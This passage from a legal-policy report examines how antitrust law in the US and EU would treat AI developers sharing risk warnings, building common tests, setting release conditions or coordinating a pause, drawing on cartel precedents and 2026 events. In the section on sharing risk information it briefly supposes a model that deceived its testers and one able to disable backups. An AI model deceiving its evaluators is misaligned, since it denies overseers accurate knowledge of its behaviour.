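One company, Delta, refused to endorse the new solution, but the government went ahead. A private agreement could not have bound Delta without its consent. Legislation also settled the antitrust problem. Electricity prices may have risen as the ACM predicted, but an elected government had decided the cost was worth paying.

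### The pork producers' cull

In spring 2020, outbreaks of COVID-19 shut many American slaughterhouses. By late April, about 44 percent of the country's pork-processing capacity was out of action, according to the National Pork Producers Council's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020). Farmers could not wait, because pigs heavier than about 330 pounds no longer fit the processing equipment and nobody will buy them. The council, which represents pig farmers, expected that farmers would have to kill about 700,000 pigs a week.

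Most farmers lacked both the equipment and the experience to kill and dispose of so many pigs. The council wanted to help officials organise the work, run central sites and advise farmers on methods. It argued that an uncoordinated cull might kill more animals than necessary. It promised not to let competitors discuss prices, and it expected the arrangement to last no more than about six months.

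The Justice Department answered within a week. In *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure*, Delrahim (2020) wrote that the department did not currently intend to challenge the plan. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) would direct and supervise most of the cooperation. The rest mainly involved advice on how to carry out a cull, which was of little use for fixing prices. The letter would remain in effect for one year.

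Each farmer would decide alone how many pigs to kill, so the letter did not approve an agreement to produce less. The USDA would tell farmers where to take the animals but not how many to bring. The Justice Department understood that farmers would kill only pigs that could no longer be sold because of the closures. Delrahim warned that he would have serious concerns if companies in the industry, such as meat processors, coordinated in ways that made it easier to restrict output or fix prices.

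In a similar arrangement for AI, a government agency might help developers shut down dangerous systems safely, while each developer decided for itself whether to do so. But a pause requires developers to decide together whether and when to stop, which the pork producers had not asked to do.

### The smog case

American car makers began working together on air pollution in the 1950s, when Los Angeles was often covered in smog. In 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free, and they presented the joint programme as a way to solve the problem faster.

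In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in a federal court in Los Angeles. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The department had come to believe that the companies were using their patent-sharing agreement to slow this work. Because they shared patents for free, no company could profit much from inventing a better device. The companies had also allegedly agreed not to advertise their own progress and to install new devices only on dates that suited them all.

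The government's most damaging allegation was that in 1964 the car makers agreed to tell California officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state could require such controls once it had approved suitable devices. After it approved devices from four outside manufacturers, the car makers found that they could equip their 1966 models.

The companies denied wrongdoing and settled before trial that autumn through a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiate. The decree banned them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, required them to license the shared patents free of charge, and restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the government's account was true or whether such an agreement would have been illegal per se.

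### The European fines for limiting emission cleaning

Half a century later the European Commission brought a similar case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Their diesel cars removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills, but it takes up space and costs money.

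The companies' engineers met regularly to discuss the technology. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also decided not to compete by cleaning exhaust gas better than the law required, although their technology could do so.

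In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Daimler received immunity because it had revealed the cartel. The emissions news site DieselNet notes that this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development; the companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers.

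The European Commission considered the agreement capable "by its very nature" of restricting competition over the features of new cars, and so of limiting technical development and customers' choice. But it accepted some of the engineers' joint work, telling the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. This could reassure AI developers somewhat when they design common tests or tools, as long as they do not also agree on how good their safeguards will be.

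### Why a pause could still look like a limit on innovation

The car makers held back equipment that protected the public from their products, whereas developers that paused would hold back the product itself because it might be dangerous. More competition between the car makers would probably have made the air cleaner, but AI developers say that competition pushes them to take risks. A pause would also set a minimum level of caution that any developer could exceed, while the European car makers in effect set a maximum.

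This difference should matter when an authority weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm, but it may matter much less when a court decides whether the agreement restricts competition in the first place. Requiring a minimum level of caution also limits capability, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Article 101 names limits on technical development without distinguishing welcome technologies from dangerous ones. The Commission also objected that the car makers had removed their uncertainty about what their rivals would do, and a pause would deliberately remove the same uncertainty among AI developers.

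The dangerous part of a new model is also hard to separate from the useful part. A model that could help someone build a weapon might also refuse harmful requests more reliably than the one it replaced, or find flaws in hospital software before criminals did. An agreement that delayed the model would also delay those improvements. A plaintiff could then describe the pause as a repeat of the car makers' agreement, with rivals holding back a safer product.

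Judges would probably ask who gained. Smaller AdBlue tanks saved the car makers money, and a pause could save developers a great deal on training while giving those behind the leader time to catch up. The smog case would make a court more suspicious, because the American companies had also described their cooperation as a public service, and had told regulators that something was impossible when, according to the government, it was not. Developers that jointly told a government how long they needed to make their models safe could face the same accusation.

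AI developers could make a pause agreement less like the car makers' agreement by not restricting safety work. Each developer would remain free to improve its safeguards, publish its research and announce that it had exceeded the agreed minimum. Evidence from outside the companies that the delayed models were dangerous would also help, since the car makers could hardly have produced evidence that better pollution controls were bad for the public.

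### What separated the permitted agreements from the rest

| Agreement | Outcome | Duration | Public role | What the companies still decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fibres | Exempted, 1984 | Fixed period | Commission exemption | Prices and sales |
| Dutch bricks | Exempted, 1994 | Fixed period | Commission exemption | Prices and sales |
| Washing machines | Exempted, 2000 | Until end of 2001 | Commission exemption, with later reports | Prices, brands and performance |
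| Pork cull | No objection, 2020 | Letter lasted one year | USDA direction and supervision | How many pigs to kill |
| Irish beef | Prohibited | Bans of two and five years | Government study and task force in favour | Prices, and output subject to a levy |
| Dutch coal | Negative opinion, 2013 | Effects until 2021 | Part of a national pact | Prices and the use of other plants |
| American smog controls | Settled, 1969 | No planned end | Regulators allegedly misled | Most other features of their cars |
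| European emission cleaning | Fined, 2021 | About five years of meetings | None | Most other features of their cars |

All the permitted agreements were temporary, but so were the beef restrictions, and the coal plan would have made no difference after 2021. A time limit therefore seems helpful but not sufficient. For a pause, a fixed end date would be easier to defend than a promise to resume once models were safe, unless someone other than the developers decided when they were safe.

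Government encouragement gave companies much less protection than government control. Irish ministers had received advice to shrink the beef industry, and the Dutch government had signed the pact that included the coal closures, but neither fact protected the companies. In the pork case, by contrast, officials would direct the cooperation as it happened. The European exemptions were somewhere in between, because the Commission examined each agreement and could revoke its approval.

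Measured benefits best explain why the washing machine agreement was allowed and the coal plant agreement was not. The Commission found more than €7 of environmental benefit for each extra euro that washing machine buyers paid, while the ACM found about 40 cents for each extra euro that electricity users would pay. The fibre and brick exemptions depended more on a general belief that a smaller industry would be healthier. They are also old, and the Commission's response to the beef judgment suggests that companies should not count on getting similar exemptions now.

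Market share alone did not determine which group got an exemption. The washing machine makers had more than 95 percent of their market and got one, while the beef processors had about 93 percent and did not. The washing machine makers could still take customers from one another by building a better or cheaper machine. The beef processors could also grow, but they had to pay the €11 levy on each additional animal, and they had made it harder for a newcomer to buy a plant. A pause would be easier to defend if developers kept competing on the price, service and safety of their existing models, and if new companies could join on the same terms.

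Customers of the companies that won permission also gave up things they could easily do without: idle factories, wasteful washing machines and pigs that no slaughterhouse could process. In the two pollution cases, customers had to wait for something better than they already had. People who use AI would have to do the same under a pause, so its sponsors would need much stronger evidence of the danger than the washing machine makers needed of savings on electricity bills.

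## Whether a letter could cover safety commitments short of a pause

Frontier developers already cooperate on safety, apparently without a letter from any competition authority. They could probably get one for sharing warnings or running a common test, since both resemble plans the US Justice Department has approved. Shared conditions for release would be much harder to clear, because they limit what the companies sell.

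### What developers already do together

The clearest agreement between companies is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement. The forum announced in March 2025 that the arrangement covered threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability particular to frontier AI. Felstead found very few public details about how it works, so outsiders cannot tell how much members reveal about unreleased models. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025 also required an agreement between rivals.

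The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made around the May 2024 summit in Seoul, are mostly separate promises. Each company promised to publish its own plan for managing severe risks and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies did not agree on common thresholds, so one could continue at a level of risk that would make another stop. This makes the commitments weaker as a safety standard but easier to defend under antitrust law.

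The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to classify. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, give their oversight staff enough power, accept outside evaluation and have an independent board committee review their progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

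On paper, each company promised the government that it would police itself. But *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft and circulated it before the companies met Trump, and that Nvidia's chief executive helped gather support. A plaintiff could use these facts to start building a case that the companies had also agreed with one another. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting and did not sign.

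The accord's contents give a plaintiff much weaker grounds for an antitrust claim. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six companies accepted in December. By December 31 each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. None of these steps restricts what a company may sell. The companies could still create an antitrust problem if several hired the same auditor, who would then know about rivals' unreleased models.

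FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on these dates with the companies. His involvement may reassure them, but it does not give them the protection of a Commission advisory opinion.

Two broader declarations followed. In November 2026, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. Governments signed too, but to share alerts, the companies would have to exchange information directly or through a third party. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signers of the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Because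 an outsider wrote the text, it is probably weaker evidence of a deal between rivals than a draft by Meta would be.

The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble getting a business review letter for its existing arrangement, because the Justice Department reviews only proposed conduct. The Forum could ask about expanding the arrangement to include, for example, detailed reports on unreleased models.

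### Sharing risk information

The closest approved precedent is the energy companies' exchange of security warnings, which the Justice Department cleared in 2000. The department's 2014 CyberPoint letter covered a similar exchange that also allowed anonymous reporting and follow-up questions.

The main antitrust risk is that a warning will reveal business plans. Suppose a developer reports that its next model can disable a company's backups without being told how. A rival would learn that the model exists, that it has finished much of its training and that it is good at long software tasks. Felstead warns that details such as expected release dates could weaken competition even if the companies never agree on anything.

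A letter would probably require reports to follow a standard form. Each report would describe the danger, how to detect it and any known fix, but leave out the model's name, size and release date. Members would promise not to discuss prices or launches, and each would decide alone how to respond to a report. Any developer able to keep the material secure could join. An independent body could remove identifying details from the reports. Because this takes time, the rules would need to let companies speak directly in an emergency, with a written record of what they said.

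Some exchanges may not need a letter. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides that companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. Courts must apply this exemption, but they can disagree with a business review letter. A warning about hackers trying to steal a model would very likely qualify, but a report that a model had deceived its testers probably would not, unless it also exposed a security weakness. Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so developers would need to check that it was in force.

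The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill with a similar exemption for information about "frontier model risk", which would cover the report about deception. The bill would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit.

### Common tests

The smokeless tobacco companies' joint work on measuring nicotine is the closest precedent for a common test of AI models. The Justice Department cleared it in 1993, when the companies were agreeing only on a measurement method.

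The risk grows if developers start coordinating their businesses while they design the test. Felstead gives the example of two developers that decide to avoid duplicated effort by having one serve businesses and the other consumers. That would divide the market, which courts condemn per se. They would have the same problem if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more testing. A letter would probably require them to keep sales and pricing staff out of the work and to limit meetings to the test.

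Developers could also file the project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages for qualifying joint research. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But its guarantee of rule-of-reason treatment applies to companies "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture. Researchers who cooperate informally may therefore have less protection than companies that sign a contract, even though a written agreement usually makes an antitrust case easier to prove.

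### Drafting a request for a shared test

Suppose four frontier developers want an independent nonprofit to test whether new models could help someone attack a power grid. Each developer would submit its models before release. Nobody has published such a request, but under the Justice Department's procedure it might look roughly like this:

1. The four developers and the testing body apply together, and explain who governs the body and who pays for it.
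2. They attach the draft contract, test procedure, fees and confidentiality rules. They also describe any oral understandings, including about what a developer will do if its model does badly.
3. They attach a sample report with invented results, and say who will see each part of it and when.
4. They name the developers that are not taking part, estimate their market shares and say whether the group turned any of them away.
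5. They list their largest customers, in case the Division wants to hear from them.
6. They explain why they need a common test, and why it would not be enough for each developer to publish the results of its own.
7. They hand over internal documents that discuss whether the plan is legal or how it might affect prices.

The sixth part would need careful drafting. After the engineers' case, the developers could not rely on the argument that the test makes the public safer. They would do better to argue that one test costs less than four and lets a bank or hospital compare models before buying one. Both are benefits to competition that the Division can weigh.

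The seventh part might be the most awkward. Leaders of several AI companies have publicly supported slowing development. If an executive's email described the common test as the first step toward a joint slowdown, officials would have reason to read the rest of the request as preparation for one. Leaving the email out would be worse, because the Division's record of never prosecuting applicants covers only those that made full disclosure.

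The applicants would also have to ask the Division to keep the test questions out of its public file, since a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid might help someone planning such an attack.

Small changes in design could decide the outcome.

| Design choice | Easier to approve | Likely to endanger approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a result before release | Only the developer that submitted the model | All four developers |
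| What happens after a bad result | Each developer decides alone | All four delay similar models |
| Who writes the test | Outside experts, after public comment | The four developers, by vote |
| Who can use it | Any developer, on equal terms | The founders and anyone they admit |
| When testing takes place | Whenever a developer asks, in confidence | On a shared calendar that reveals launch plans |
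| What it costs | A fee that depends on the developer's size | A flat fee that only large companies can easily pay |

Published averages could reveal individual results. If only two developers submitted models in a quarter and the body published an average score of 60 percent, the developer that scored 50 percent would know that its rival had scored 70. The body should wait to publish an average until it has enough results that no developer can work out another's score.

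The choices that make approval easier also make the test less useful for safety. A developer that receives a bad score in private can ignore it and release the model anyway. To address this, the body could publish each score on the day the model comes out. Customers, insurers and governments could then react to the score, and developers would expect them to, without having promised one another anything. The body could also report urgent dangers to a government agency before release.

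The request would have a good chance of approval with the choices in the middle column. If the developers agreed to delay their models after one of them failed, they would be asking the Division to approve a form of coordinated pause.

### Shared conditions for release

Companies have obtained few approvals for anything like a shared condition for release. The nearest is the mild 2008 rule on accrediting audience-rating services.

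Frontier developers could instead follow the approach of VITA's patent policy, with each publishing its own release conditions in a common format. One might promise strong safeguards for any model that scores above 40 percent on the power-grid test, while another might set the threshold at 60 percent. Customers could compare the two, and each company could change its threshold without asking the other. The Seoul commitments already come close to this arrangement, and a letter covering it seems achievable.

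A common threshold would carry more risk. If all the developers promised not to release a model that scored above 50 percent unless it had specified safeguards, they would be agreeing to keep some products off the market. That would not necessarily make the agreement illegal per se. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about safety standards for electrical wiring, the Supreme Court recognised that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products. It added that such standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents companies with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

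A developer seeking a letter would therefore want outside experts to set the threshold. The condition for release should concern safeguards, so that a company could release even a very capable model once it was properly protected. Any equally effective safeguard should count. Each developer would judge for itself whether it had met the standard, and could adopt a stricter one or leave the agreement without penalty.

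The Justice Department might clear a recommended standard of this kind, but it would be much less likely to clear a binding one. It could also easily decline to say whether it would challenge an untried plan. The government threatened to sue over the drug makers' price limit even though that limit was also voluntary.

Staged access raises the same problem. A developer may decide by itself to give a new model only to security firms for the first three months. If four developers agree on that three-month period, all their other customers have to wait, and none of the four can win business by releasing sooner. Developers that want a common waiting period would face less antitrust risk if they asked the government to require one.

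### Why developers may prefer general guidance

In 2025, Felstead saw no legal barrier to frontier developers requesting a business review, and wondered why none had. He suggested they might fear that the Justice Department would decline to state its intentions, leaving them with more uncertainty and the worry of an investigation. He proposed that the department encourage them to apply. In his March 2026 article, he called a request a "more onerous" alternative to new guidelines.

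The department has since invited requests from companies in general. A senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. It is still reasonable to fear an unhelpful answer, particularly for release conditions, even though this seems like a reason to apply.

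General guidance would spare developers from having to disclose their plans, and newcomers could rely on it too. The 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors provided such guidance for almost 25 years, and explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason.

The leading developers would have had too much market share to qualify for the guidelines' 20 percent safety zone. A second zone, for joint research, looks more useful, though Felstead doubts that it would have helped them either. It had no market share limit and required only that at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A safety project between two developers might well have left three comparable efforts elsewhere, but a project that included every major developer would not have.

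The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because, they said, the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect developments in Sherman Act law. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He now chairs the agency, and Felstead sees this as a chance for new guidelines that encourage safety research. Felstead would like an express safe harbour, or at least a statement that the agencies will judge such work under the rule of reason. The agencies could also issue a short policy statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

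The antitrust agencies opened their inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No new guidelines appear to have come out by early December. The guidelines may also barely address AI safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, introduced the subject with algorithmic pricing, AI-driven platforms and information sharing, which mostly concern how companies might use AI to compete less.

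In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety reasons. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption from Congress but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Two mentioned business review letters, and one of them asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another respondent preferred guidance because the agencies could amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress could change a statute. That flexibility is also a weakness, since the agencies withdrew the last guidelines without a replacement ready.

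Guidelines could cover simple cases, such as a warning about a stolen password, with letters used for projects such as the power-grid test, where approval depends on who sees which result.

### Whether lawful cooperation needs a letter

Some experts think developers should go ahead without a letter. One member of the Chamber's panel argued that a standards organisation might handle safety within existing law, and that there was little reason to add special exceptions. Felstead thinks that joint testing, incident reports and shared evaluation models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most of this work. He adds that the agencies do not open an investigation whenever competitors meet, because investigations take a lot of time and money.

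The companies' behaviour partly supports this view. They created the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, tested one another's public models and signed the White House accord without publicly obtaining a letter. If lawyers came to expect a letter for every safety project, researchers might wait half a year to share something they could otherwise have shared the same day.

But companies often seek a letter for plans that are probably legal. Most that received one had proposed something fairly harmless and wanted confirmation before spending money on it. AI developers have also held back from some joint work, such as testing one another's unreleased models, and antitrust law may be part of the reason.

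Developers could sensibly share ordinary security warnings now, with the usual precautions, and ask for a letter before starting regular tests of unreleased models. The warnings are urgent and closely resemble conduct the agencies have publicly accepted. A testing programme takes months to set up, so the developers could apply once they had a detailed draft and finish preparing while they waited. They would have less reason to request a letter for a single small experiment.

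### Whether common standards would shut out smaller rivals

Another member of the Chamber's panel warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. *Allied Tube* is a good example. In 1980, a fire safety association was about to vote on a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring in its model electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel companies' campaign as protected lobbying.

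An association can also be liable for what its volunteers do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with one manufacturer used their positions on an engineering society's committee to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable. The power-grid testing body would therefore have its own reasons to keep developers' employees from interpreting the rules.

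The cost of a test might be enough to harm smaller AI developers, even if their larger rivals never rigged a vote. Suppose testing one model thoroughly costs $300,000. That adds 0.06 percent to the cost of a model that took $500 million to develop, but 6 percent to the cost of one that took $5 million. If large customers insisted on the test, the smaller developer would have to pay for it or lose them. A sliding fee would help, as would a short first test that let clearly weak models skip the rest.

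Some safeguards could exclude a whole business model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run them, so they cannot monitor every user or recall a model later. A rule requiring monitoring would exclude these developers even if their models could do nothing dangerous. But if a model could help someone attack a power grid, the lack of monitoring would be a safety problem. The standard should therefore apply only to models that have shown the dangerous capability, and the group would need evidence that other safeguards do not work.

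In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major companies met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy with how the largest companies and the government were making rules together. The Trump administration has also accused large AI companies of "moat-digging" in seeking a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials who hold that view would look closely at any request from the market leaders.

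A business review could help smaller rivals, because the applicants have to name the competitors they left out and the Division can ask those competitors what they think. Neither safeguard applies when companies write a standard without applying for a letter. But the Division usually publishes the request only with its answer, so a small developer that nobody contacted may hear of the standard too late to object. The applicants could avoid this by publishing the draft standard before they apply and attaching any objections to their request.

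## Whether a letter could cover a coordinated pause

None of the favourable letters in the US Justice Department's digests let competitors agree to produce less or release products later, so a letter for a coordinated pause would have no precedent there. Developers could still make a case for one, but its strength would depend on what they agreed to do, and the main proposals differ on that.

### What the proposals ask of developers

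According to Felstead, the most developed proposal is *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). Under this proposal, if a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and other companies stop work on similar models. Work resumes after someone has investigated the danger and found a way to reduce it. Depending on the version, developers would stop only because of public pressure, because they had all signed a contract, or because each had a separate contract with the same auditor.

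In June 2026 Anthropic described a broader pause, which would have to meet these conditions:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have really stopped.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic did not think verification would be easy. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Governments have verified arms treaties, but they took decades to build the systems and trust needed to do it. A letter about slowing AI development, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, likewise called for a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

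Developers stop under Alaga and Schuett's scheme only after a particular model fails a test, but under Anthropic's conditions they could stop because the whole field was moving too fast, even if every model had passed.

For a competition authority's letter to make either kind of pause legally safe, five things would have to be true:

1. The developers can describe the pause precisely enough for officials to review it.
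2. The pause escapes the American per se rule and the EU's category of restrictions by object.
3. Safety counts as a benefit that can outweigh the lost competition.
4. The authorities are willing to give the assurance.
5. The assurance protects the developers from the people likely to sue.

An argument with five premises can fail even if each one seems fairly likely. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent. The real premises are not independent, and in Europe the developers might not need the second, but one weak premise can still make the plan fail.

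### Describing the pause precisely

Officials need a finished plan, and a promise to "slow down if things get dangerous" is too vague. The first difficulty is defining what would trigger the pause. Developers could promise not to start any training run above a certain amount of computation, which is specific enough for officials to work with. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers keep getting more out of the same computation, so a limit that stops dangerous models this year may miss them next year. A test of what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but someone has to choose the test and interpret the results.

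Verifying a pause creates its own antitrust problem. To check that a rival has stopped, a developer would want to know how the rival is using its data centres and when it had planned its next training run, which is information competitors should not have. An independent inspector could collect it and tell the developers only whether each company was complying.

An authority could approve a pause before anyone has solved the problem of verifying compliance. The Justice Department approved the energy companies' security exchange without proof that every member would follow the rules, and a letter about a pause would likewise cover what the companies had promised to do. Cheating would matter more when the companies tried to show that the pause's benefits outweighed its harms, because customers would wait longer for new models while the cheater went on building them.

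The condition for ending the pause is harder to write. "When the models are safe" is too vague for officials to review, and "when all the developers agree" would give each developer a veto over its rivals' products. A fixed date is precise but unrelated to the danger. The developers could combine a condition with a deadline, so that work resumes when an outside body certifies that a named safeguard works, or after nine months if the body has not decided by then.

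None of this seems impossible. Lawyers often write contracts about uncertain future events, and developers would have to agree on what starts and ends a pause whether or not they sought a letter. But the letter would cover only the pause they described. If the test became obsolete and they replaced it, they would have to request another letter.

### Avoiding automatic condemnation

A contract between rivals to stop developing products risks per se condemnation as a naked output restriction, one that serves no larger joint project. Felstead thinks the agencies could help by saying in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead.

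In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the per se rule does not need a new justification for every industry. Doctors had agreed on the maximum fees they would charge patients with certain insurance plans, and they pointed out that courts had little antitrust experience with health care. The decision weakens any argument by developers that courts should study a coordinated pause before condemning it because they have never seen an agreement like it. Developers could try to distinguish the case because it concerned prices, but courts also have plenty of experience with output restrictions.

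A good cause is not much of a defence either. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended people too poor to pay, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that low pay led to poor legal defence, and the city gave in. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se and that its social justification did not make it any less unlawful. A coordinated pause would be uncomfortably similar, because developers would also be agreeing to stop work until a public-spirited condition was met. They could answer that the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, whereas a pause would cost developers sales. But a pause would also save them a great deal on training, and it could protect the leading developer's position.

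A better argument relies on the law of ancillary restraints. Courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. If several developers set up a joint testing programme, and one that reports a dangerous result has to hold back its model while its rivals continue, it has a reason to test less rigorously or not report what it finds. If the others also pause, it can report honestly without falling behind, so on this view the testing programme needs the pause to work.

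The government would reply that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without agreeing to any pause. The developers could say that those models were already on the market, so neither company had a launch at stake. This seems to be the best argument for the rule of reason, but it works only for a pause triggered by a failed test, because a general slowdown would not serve any joint project.

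In Europe, developers could try to rely on *Wouters* (2002), in which the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The ban restricted competition, but it was reasonably necessary for lawyers to practise properly, so it did not infringe what is now Article 101(1). In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court made clear that this reasoning does not apply to restrictions by object. A coordinated pause would probably be such a restriction, given the judgment against the Irish beef processors and the fines on the car makers.

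That would not end the matter in the EU, because the developers could still rely on Article 101(3).

### Whether safety counts

The US Supreme Court ruled that the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 thought this decision arguably also stops the antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The expert added that the agencies lack the expertise to do so, and that accepting safety as a justification would lead to demands that they accept other social aims too.

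Developers could cite *United States v. Brown University* (1993) as an example of a court looking beyond price. MIT and the Ivy League universities gave financial aid only according to need, and they used to agree on how much to offer each student admitted by more than one of them. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to take seriously the claim that this arrangement let more poor students attend. The case settled before a new trial. However, the judges were discussing nonprofit universities, and they could describe wider access as giving students more choice, whereas a pause gives customers less.

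Developers might do better to describe safety as part of the product. A bank, for example, might pay for an AI agent that does not delete its records. But this argument supports only safeguards that customers value, so it does not justify making the bank wait for a model that might help a stranger build a weapon.

The Antitrust Division could issue a business review letter without concluding that a coordinated pause is legal, because the letter states only whether the Division intends to sue. Officials could decide that suing over a pause during an emergency would be a poor use of their staff, even if they could win. But the Division's published letters almost always explain why a plan is unlikely to harm competition. If the Division wrote that a pause was probably illegal but approved it anyway, the letter would strengthen any private plaintiff's case against the developers.

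Developers have more arguments available under Article 101(3). To help show that a joint pause is indispensable, they could cite Anthropic's point that a developer pausing alone would only change who is in the lead. They could also argue that some competition would survive, because they would still be competing to sell their existing models.

The benefit is harder to show, both because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe and because a pause may only postpone the danger. Suppose a model that can attack hospital computers is due in January, and hospitals will finish fixing their systems in April. A three-month pause would protect them. If nobody is fixing the systems, the same pause would move the attacks from January to April, and patients would be hardly better off. An application to the European Commission would therefore need to explain who will do what during the pause and why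 they will finish in time. Evidence that the technology is moving fast would not be enough to show a benefit.

### Whether the authorities are willing

In September 2026, American officials mostly reacted with suspicion to a request for help with a slowdown.

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as a call to slow AI development, with a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least enable them to talk. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the government need not take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google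 DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but did not think the companies needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work.

Three days after the essay appeared, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said it was a reason for alarm when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulation would keep newcomers out, and adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. He did not name Anthropic. Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and, according to Fortune, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".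 The administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging".

Ferguson has a point. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". A leading developer would make the same proposal whether it was sincere or cynical, and a competition official cannot easily tell which it is.

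But his objection only partly applies to a letter, which exempts nobody from the law and can be withdrawn. Developers could also apply without asking for any regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Amodei asked for a waiver for conversations, which is less than permission to pause, and the Justice Department cleared conversations for the clothing companies in 1996. A request limited to discussing how a pause might work, with lawyers present and no decisions made, would have a much better chance than a request to carry one out.

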